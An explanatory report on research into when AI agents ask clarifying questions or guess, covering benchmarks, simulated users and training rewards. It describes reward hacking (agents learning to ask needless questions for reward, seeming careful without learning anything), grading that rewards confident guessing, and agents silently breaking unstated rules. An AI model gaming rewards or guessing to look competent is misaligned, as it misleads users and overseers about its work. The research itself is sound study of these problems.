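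GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, passing 67% of the tasks after asking questions. Claude Opus 5 passed 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 60%, but these differences could be chance. Only GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash also did the tasks without questions and with complete requirements, so it isn't clear how many of GPT-6 Astra's failures better questions could have prevented.

Li, Wang and colleagues told the agents to clarify essential details, so their test measures how well agents ask when told to, not whether they know when to ask. A second model also checked the client's answers before the agent saw them, which rarely happens with real clients.

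Agents did worse when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 website tasks, such as ordering food or comparing products. Simulated users of different ages and backgrounds reworded the original instructions, sometimes leaving things out or adding requests. Average task completion fell from 69% to 44%.

Users left the most unsaid on tasks that involved finding information. On these tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. None of the other seven models asked in more than 5%.

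The nine models asked 609 questions. Only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said and 23% were about neither. Some of the questions about things the user had already said were probably useful, since an agent may reasonably confirm details before it sends an email.

Making agents ask more questions didn't help. When Li, Cao and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its completion rate on the reworded requests barely changed, from 43.4% to 42.1%. On tasks that required action and came with complete instructions, the rate fell from 58% to 47%.

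One reason was that the simulated users answered unnecessary questions by inventing requirements. In one case the agent asked which year the user meant, and every simulated user named 2025 or 2026, although the website only had data for 2024. This is partly a flaw in the test, but a real manager asked about something they have never considered may also make up a preference.

Better questions would also solve only part of the problem. In 60% of the runs that did worse than with the original instructions, the agent acted on something the user had said but got it wrong. Only 17% did worse solely because of requirements the user hadn't mentioned.

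### Which gaps do agents overlook?

Agents seem to notice missing information if it stops them from working. Huang and colleagues removed either the goal of a task or a rule about how to do it. Without the goal, agents completed only 14% of tasks, compared with 77% with full instructions. Without the rule, they still completed 77.5%, but every completed run broke the missing rule.

The agents seldom asked whether there was a rule they hadn't been told about. Huang and colleagues didn't answer the agents' questions, but they estimated that if each question had brought the agent the full instructions, success would have risen by 24 points when the goal was missing and by only 3 points when the rule was missing.

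An agent archiving customer records will get stuck if it doesn't know where the archive is, and may well ask. If it doesn't know that the company never archives accounts with unpaid bills, the task will seem to go smoothly. Developers should therefore tell agents to check for such rules before taking actions that could do harm.

The harness, the software around the model, also affects how often an agent asks. Huang and colleagues ran five models in each of four harnesses. Averaged across the kinds of gap, agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. A developer whose agent asks too little may be able to fix this without changing the model.

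Agents also have trouble telling which facts matter, as Tang and colleagues found with the 43 planning tasks described earlier. In this test, Ask2Decide, published in November 2026, the agent could ask questions before submitting a plan and could revise the plan twice if the user rejected it.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans that were infeasible | Final plans that were infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
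| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% |

When agents had all the facts from the start, only 5–28% of their first plans were infeasible. GPT-6.1 Sol asked the most questions and had the best first plans, but it didn't aim its questions well. On 17 of the larger tasks, it asked about 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the decisive facts and 39% of the similar-looking facts that made no difference.

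The test is strict in that the user answers only questions about a specific thing, such as a particular van. Asking "Are there any other constraints?" gets no useful answer, though a real dispatcher would probably reply that one van has to be back by ten. Stronger models might also do better, since three of the four tested were lighter "Flash" versions.

The final plans were more alike than the first ones, because even an agent that has asked nothing learns from a rejection that its plan is wrong. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked any questions, yet the share of its plans that were infeasible fell from 98% to 58%. A test that scores only the final result can therefore make an agent look better at asking than it is. In real work, the vans may already have left by the time anyone notices the mistake.

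### How realistic are simulated users?

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the user in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies rejected it (for example, "that won't work") or gave a hint, without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated user did this in only 7% of replies and tended to explain why the plan wouldn't work.

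The same agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced an infeasible first plan in 33% of sessions with people and 49% of sessions with the simulated user. Its final plan was infeasible in 8% and 6% of sessions, respectively. The simulated user therefore made the agent's first plans look worse, but not its final plans. The participants worked from notes about the task and weren't real dispatchers, who might explain more or less.

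Tang and colleagues then built a simulated user that matched people's replies more closely and left out the correcting fact 48% of the time, and used it to test the four models. On 24 tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 16 infeasible first plans with this simulated user and 14 with the ordinary one, so their main conclusion doesn't depend on which one they used.

The 43% figure doesn't apply directly to LHAW, because LHAW's simulated user answers questions but doesn't judge finished work. But that user has every missing fact. A real manager may not have chosen a cut-off date yet, or may misunderstand the question, so the rise from 47% to 78% probably overstates how much Claude Opus 4.5 would gain from asking in an office. Matsnev made asking even easier by revealing the whole original goal in response to any request for clarification, so a vague question worked as well as a precise one.

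The finding casts more doubt on methods such as REVOIR, which asks fewer questions by relying on users to correct mistakes. If real users often say only that an answer is wrong, the agent may need several more attempts or have to ask anyway. In that case, asking first is more attractive than the tests with simulated users suggest.

Other comparisons also find that simulated users behave differently from people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 451 people took the place of the simulated customers in a customer-service test. Li, Cao and colleagues report that the simulated customers were wordier and more polite, and gave more complete information at the start than the people did. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite expressions such as "please" in 39% of simulated users' turns and 20% of people's.

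*SWE-Together* (2026) seems to point the other way. Four annotators compared pairs of programming sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. But a user can sound human and still be unusually helpful, and it is hard to tell from one session that a user would almost never forget to mention the important fact.

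Real users can also lose interest in answering. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), people answered fewer questions when they used an assistant trained to clarify requests. The study suggests that people stop once they feel they have said enough. Its simulated users couldn't do this because their patience didn't depend on what they had already told the assistant. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulated users to be more difficult, for example by not cooperating with clarifying questions or gradually changing what they want.

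### What happens in real use?

Data from real use avoid the problem of simulated users, but they rarely show whether a question was necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from Anthropic's study that Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on simple ones. A sensible agent would do this, since demanding tasks usually leave more to misunderstand, but they also give an agent more opportunities to ask things that don't matter.

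*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) looked more closely at the questions in a single project, in which a person and coding agents tried to make low-level code run faster. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked the person 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to accept the current result or stop. The person often refused to stop. All the large improvements came after the person asked a question that sent the agent to look somewhere new or rejected its claim to have reached a limit, and none came after the person supplied a missing fact.

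This was only one project, and optimising code is unusual because there is nearly always something left to try. Still, it shows that counting questions can be misleading, because an agent that asks "Shall I stop here?" 24 times may look careful without learning anything about what the user wants.

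## Why do agents guess when they should ask?

Agents often overlook gaps that don't stop their work, partly because of how developers test, train and instruct them. An agent can score well by guessing even when its user would have preferred to be asked.

### Tests that reward guessing

Suppose a benchmark includes the customer-records task but has nobody to answer questions. The agent scores 1 if it archives the right accounts and 0 otherwise. If its best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* on average. Stopping to ask scores 0 because the task stays unfinished. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever *p* is above zero, even if the agent is only 5% sure.

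In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about factual questions. They prove that under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever the model believes. Asking for clarification earns no credit either. An earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), lists ten popular benchmarks, nine of which use this grading. One of the nine is SWE-bench, where an agent repairs software and passes only if the repaired code passes its tests.

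The proof doesn't strictly cover unclear requests, because it assumes that the wording alone determines whether an answer is right. It leaves out cases such as a question about "phones" from someone who means landlines. But the incentive to guess is the same if a benchmark accepts only one reading and provides no user the agent can ask.

Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and models, so the scores affect how models behave. Ranking models by accuracy alone can favour the less reliable one. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. But o4-mini answers almost every question and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors.

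One remedy is to deduct *L* points for a wrong answer and none for declining. Guessing then pays only if

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

An agent should be more than 75% sure before it guesses if the penalty for a wrong guess is 3 points, and more than 90% sure if the penalty is 9. An agent that is 80% sure what "old" means should guess under the first rule but not the second. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule in each question so that a model can adjust to it.

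They tested the idea by having four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and withhold their answer if the two disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this precaution lowered every model's score (GPT-5's fell from 0.49 to 0.42), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a rule equivalent to losing a point per error, the precaution raised every model's score (GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30).

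Stating the penalty wasn't enough by itself, however, because the models were overconfident in their answers. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have done better to answer nothing.

A more direct remedy for agents is to include a user who can reply. If the agent would succeed with probability *q* after getting an answer, and each question deducts *k* points, it should ask when *q* − *k* is greater than *p*, its probability of succeeding without asking. If *q* is 0.95 and *p* is 0.8, a question is worth asking when it deducts less than 0.15 points. Tests such as LHAW and SWE-Clar include a simulated user, but their success rates don't deduct points for questions, so an agent that does well on them may still ask too many.

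### Raters who see only one reply

Developers also train models on human preferences. Raters compare two replies to the same message, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which they will prefer. The language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites earlier work showing that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to uncertain ones, and notes that reward models learn this preference.

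When a rater compares a clarifying question with a complete answer, the question is at a disadvantage because it hasn't produced anything yet. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models so often assume one meaning of an ambiguous request. They tested a remedy, which is to judge a question by the answer it eventually leads to, but they didn't test the explanation on raters.

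Suppose half the people who ask about "football" mean the American game and half mean soccer. A direct answer about one game can satisfy only half of them, but asking which game they mean could satisfy everyone. Zhang and colleagues simulated such groups using search queries to which several people had given different answers. They scored a direct answer by the share of simulated users who expected that answer, and a clarifying question by the share who got the answer they expected after it was asked.

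The table shows how well three small models answered after asking a question, on a scale from 0 to 100. All three first learned from examples of clarifying questions.

| Further training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Preferences between single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Preferences based on the later answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ordinary preferences helped two of the models little or not at all, while looking at the later answer helped all three. Some of this gain may come from hints in the simulated users' replies, since those users knew the right answer. Zhang and colleagues removed replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it. Such hints might also explain why scores rose on questions with only one meaning.

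These models always asked, so the table shows that they learned to ask better questions, not when to ask. When Llama 2 could choose between asking and answering, its choices matched, 53.7% of the time, people's labels of which questions were ambiguous. Asking the same number of clarifying questions at random would have matched the labels 52.1% of the time.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward for each reply on how the rest of the conversation goes. During training, a simulated user continues the conversation after each possible reply. The reward depends on the final result, how much text the conversation took, and another model's rating of how interactive it was.

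In one example, a user wanted code to split a text file into words but didn't say whether to leave any out. One reply was code that dropped common words, which turned out to be wrong. The other was a question about the user's preferences. A model that rated each reply for helpfulness gave the code a higher score. A reward for correct code gave both replies zero, since one was wrong and the other had no code yet. Scoring the replies by looking two or three turns ahead clearly favoured the question.

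In a study with 201 people writing documents, training a model to ask good questions worked better than instructing it to ask. Users of CollabLLM, the trained model, were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the original model and took 10.4% less time. They also took 15.6% less time than people who used the original model with instructions to ask questions. One person complained that the instructed version "asked me the same questions over and over".

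Still, CollabLLM learned to ask some needless questions. On a set of reading questions it hadn't trained on, it asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, but also on about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

### Instructions to keep going

Developers' instructions can also discourage questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* suggests telling the model to prefer progress over clarification when a request is "already clear enough to attempt". That standard is too low for the customer records. An agent can easily attempt to archive "old" accounts, but it may archive the wrong ones.

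In later guidance, OpenAI says it designed GPT-6 Astra to be a better collaborator, so the model is more likely to ask when the answer could materially change the result. The company warns that the model may therefore stop to ask when users expect it to make reasonable assumptions and continue. This fits the tests on website tasks, where GPT-6 Astra asked more often than the other models, though it still didn't ask in most runs.

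For GPT-6.2, OpenAI recommends "reasonable, reversible assumptions" that the model states as it works. It also suggests telling the model not to offer to do the work or hand over a partial answer "unless there is no way you can proceed". Whether an agent should proceed depends largely on whether it can reverse what it does. Stating an assumption and continuing may be sensible if the agent has tested that it can restore archived accounts, but if it can't restore them, it shouldn't continue even though it is able to.

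OpenAI also describes a tool that lets GPT-6.2 ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. This makes asking more attractive because the agent doesn't have to stop working while it waits. Before it hears what "old" means, for example, it could check for duplicate records. Developers still have to stop it from archiving anything until the manager replies.

### Rewarding useful answers

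In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li and colleagues describe CIGAsk, a method that adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct answer. The first is much like the reward for Deng and colleagues' clarifier, but it measures how much the user's reply raises the likelihood of the correct answer rather than the likelihood of the user's goal.

In one example, a user asked for a company's "operating loss carryforward", but the table listed figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model that had only been told it could ask questions replied, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. After training with CIGAsk, the model asked which period the user meant. The user said 2019, and the model answered correctly.

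A copy of the model that stays fixed during training calculates this reward. When Li and colleagues used the model being trained to calculate it instead, that model learned to ask about only 23% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87% with the fixed copy.

The second reward trains the model when to ask. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear request. Answering a clear request directly earns no bonus.

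Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), first on about 1,300 example conversations and then in conversations with GPT-4o playing the user. The main test had 1,952 questions about financial tables and text. Each answer received a score from 0 to 1 based on how closely its words matched the correct answer.

The untrained 7-billion model scored 0.31 when it always answered directly, 0.18 when it always asked first, and 0.48 when it could choose. The example conversations raised the last score to 0.58, but the model then never asked. With CIGAsk, it scored 0.80, and the smaller model scored 0.67.

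The next table shows what each reward contributed in the larger model.

| Rewards | Score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 0.68 | 9% | 4% |
| Correct answer and useful reply | 0.74 | 17% | 4% |
| Correct answer and ambiguity bonus | 0.74 | 76% | 17% |
| All three | 0.80 | 87% | 26% |

Rewarding only the correct answer did little to make the model ask, even though a user was available to reply. One likely reason is that the model never asked at first, so it had few chances to learn that questions helped. The ambiguity bonus most affected when the model asked. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

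Li and colleagues used the same method to train Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, which then asked for clarification on 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones. At those rates, about one in six of its questions on this dataset would be unnecessary, compared with about three in five for Qwen2.5.

CIGAsk needs training data that labels each request as ambiguous or clear, which developers rarely have for ordinary work. It also needs a competent simulated user. With a much smaller model playing the user, the trained model asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests. Li and colleagues checked eight of the smaller model's replies and found that only one matched what the user was supposed to want.

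### Rewarding questions that users can answer

Descriptions of software problems usually lack more than one detail, so an agent has to choose what to ask about. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) first studied which details affect success. They removed different kinds of information from such descriptions and had an agent attempt 700 of the incomplete versions. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Information about the error, such as an error message, seemed to matter most, but the estimates were too uncertain to rank the kinds of information reliably.

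They also examined which questions a user could answer. A person reporting a fault can answer "Which Python version?" but is unlikely to know the answer to "What is the optimal version?" They counted a question as answerable if the complete description contained the answer and the incomplete one didn't.

They then trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks questions before a separate agent starts the repair. It learned from 3,000 examples, then practised on 1,000 more problems. Rewarding it for successful repairs would have meant running the repair agent for up to 30 steps after every set of questions, which would have taken too much computing. Instead, another model scored each set in four stages:

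1. Does the description already contain the answers?
2. Are the questions specific to this problem, and different from each other?
3. Could the user answer them?
4. Do they ask for the kinds of information that matter most?

The four scores count equally, but a set that does badly at one stage gets nothing for the later ones. This keeps CLARITI from earning points for an easy question that the description already answers.

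The table shows the results on 250 incomplete problem descriptions, with GPT-5 playing the user.

| Questions from | Problems solved | Average questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI, after the examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI, fully trained | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the complete description | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI solved only three more problems than GPT-5, which could easily be chance, but it asked 41% fewer questions. It also closed three quarters of the gap in success rate between incomplete and complete descriptions. Without the reward for answerability, its success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing, and without the reward for relevance it was 32.0%.

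Even so, only about 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable by this measure, much the same as GPT-5's. CLARITI got roughly one useful answer per problem and GPT-5 got roughly two, so CLARITI seems to have done as well with fewer answers by asking for more valuable information. Real users might answer more of the questions if they know things they didn't write down, or fewer if they have forgotten.

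### When asking becomes the goal

An agent that earns a reward for every question will learn to ask even when it doesn't need to. Without the first stage of its reward, CLARITI asked for facts that were already in the description. Told that a build had failed with exit code 1, for example, it might ask for the exit code. The user could easily answer, but the agent would learn nothing.

Each training method has some protection against this:

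- Zhang and colleagues favour the direct answer when it does as well as a question.
- Wu and colleagues deduct points for long conversations, although their reward for interactivity may encourage extra questions.
- Li and colleagues penalise questions about clear requests. But a useful reply can earn up to 0.6 points, twice the penalty, so a needless question might still pay. The training process rescales the two rewards separately, so these figures are only a rough guide.
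- Vijayvargiya and colleagues score the *proportion* of good questions, so adding a poor one lowers the reward. On one problem, GPT-5's questions were all unanswerable and CLARITI asked nothing.

However, all 250 descriptions in CLARITI's tests had something missing, so the results don't show whether it would ask no questions when it had everything it needed. CIGAsk's tests included many clear requests, so Li and colleagues could find the needless questions. Developers should include both clear and incomplete requests in their own tests.

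These methods, like the clarifier's reward, don't directly factor in how much harm a wrong guess would do, so an agent trained this way would still need mandatory triggers for dangerous actions.

### Changing how employees and agents are judged

Employees also respond to how others judge them. In Brooks and Gino's experiment, students asked for advice much less often when they were paid for seeming competent than when they were paid for correct answers. An agent that earns points only for finishing tasks without help has a similar incentive not to ask.

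A manager can tell employees that questions are welcome but can't make them believe it. The students in Ashford and Northcraft's study asked less in front of an evaluator, even when they thought nearly everyone asked. Developers, however, can change an agent's reward directly and measure the result.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) found a large change in Qwen3-8B, which rarely admitted uncertainty at first. After training that gave full credit for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, the model declined to answer 55% of the questions in one factual test. Its accuracy on those it did answer rose from 22% to 40%. In theory it could have earned full credit by never answering, so this reward needs careful checking. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that developers can adjust the balance between accuracy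 and false answers by changing the size of the reward for saying "I don't know".

Most companies that use agents can't retrain them, but they can change the instructions and choose which agent to use. If they compare agents only by how many tasks each finishes without interrupting anyone, they will tend to choose one that guesses. A company could instead give each agent a mix of clear and unclear requests, have an employee answer its questions, and count the wrongly archived accounts and the minutes the employee spent answering.
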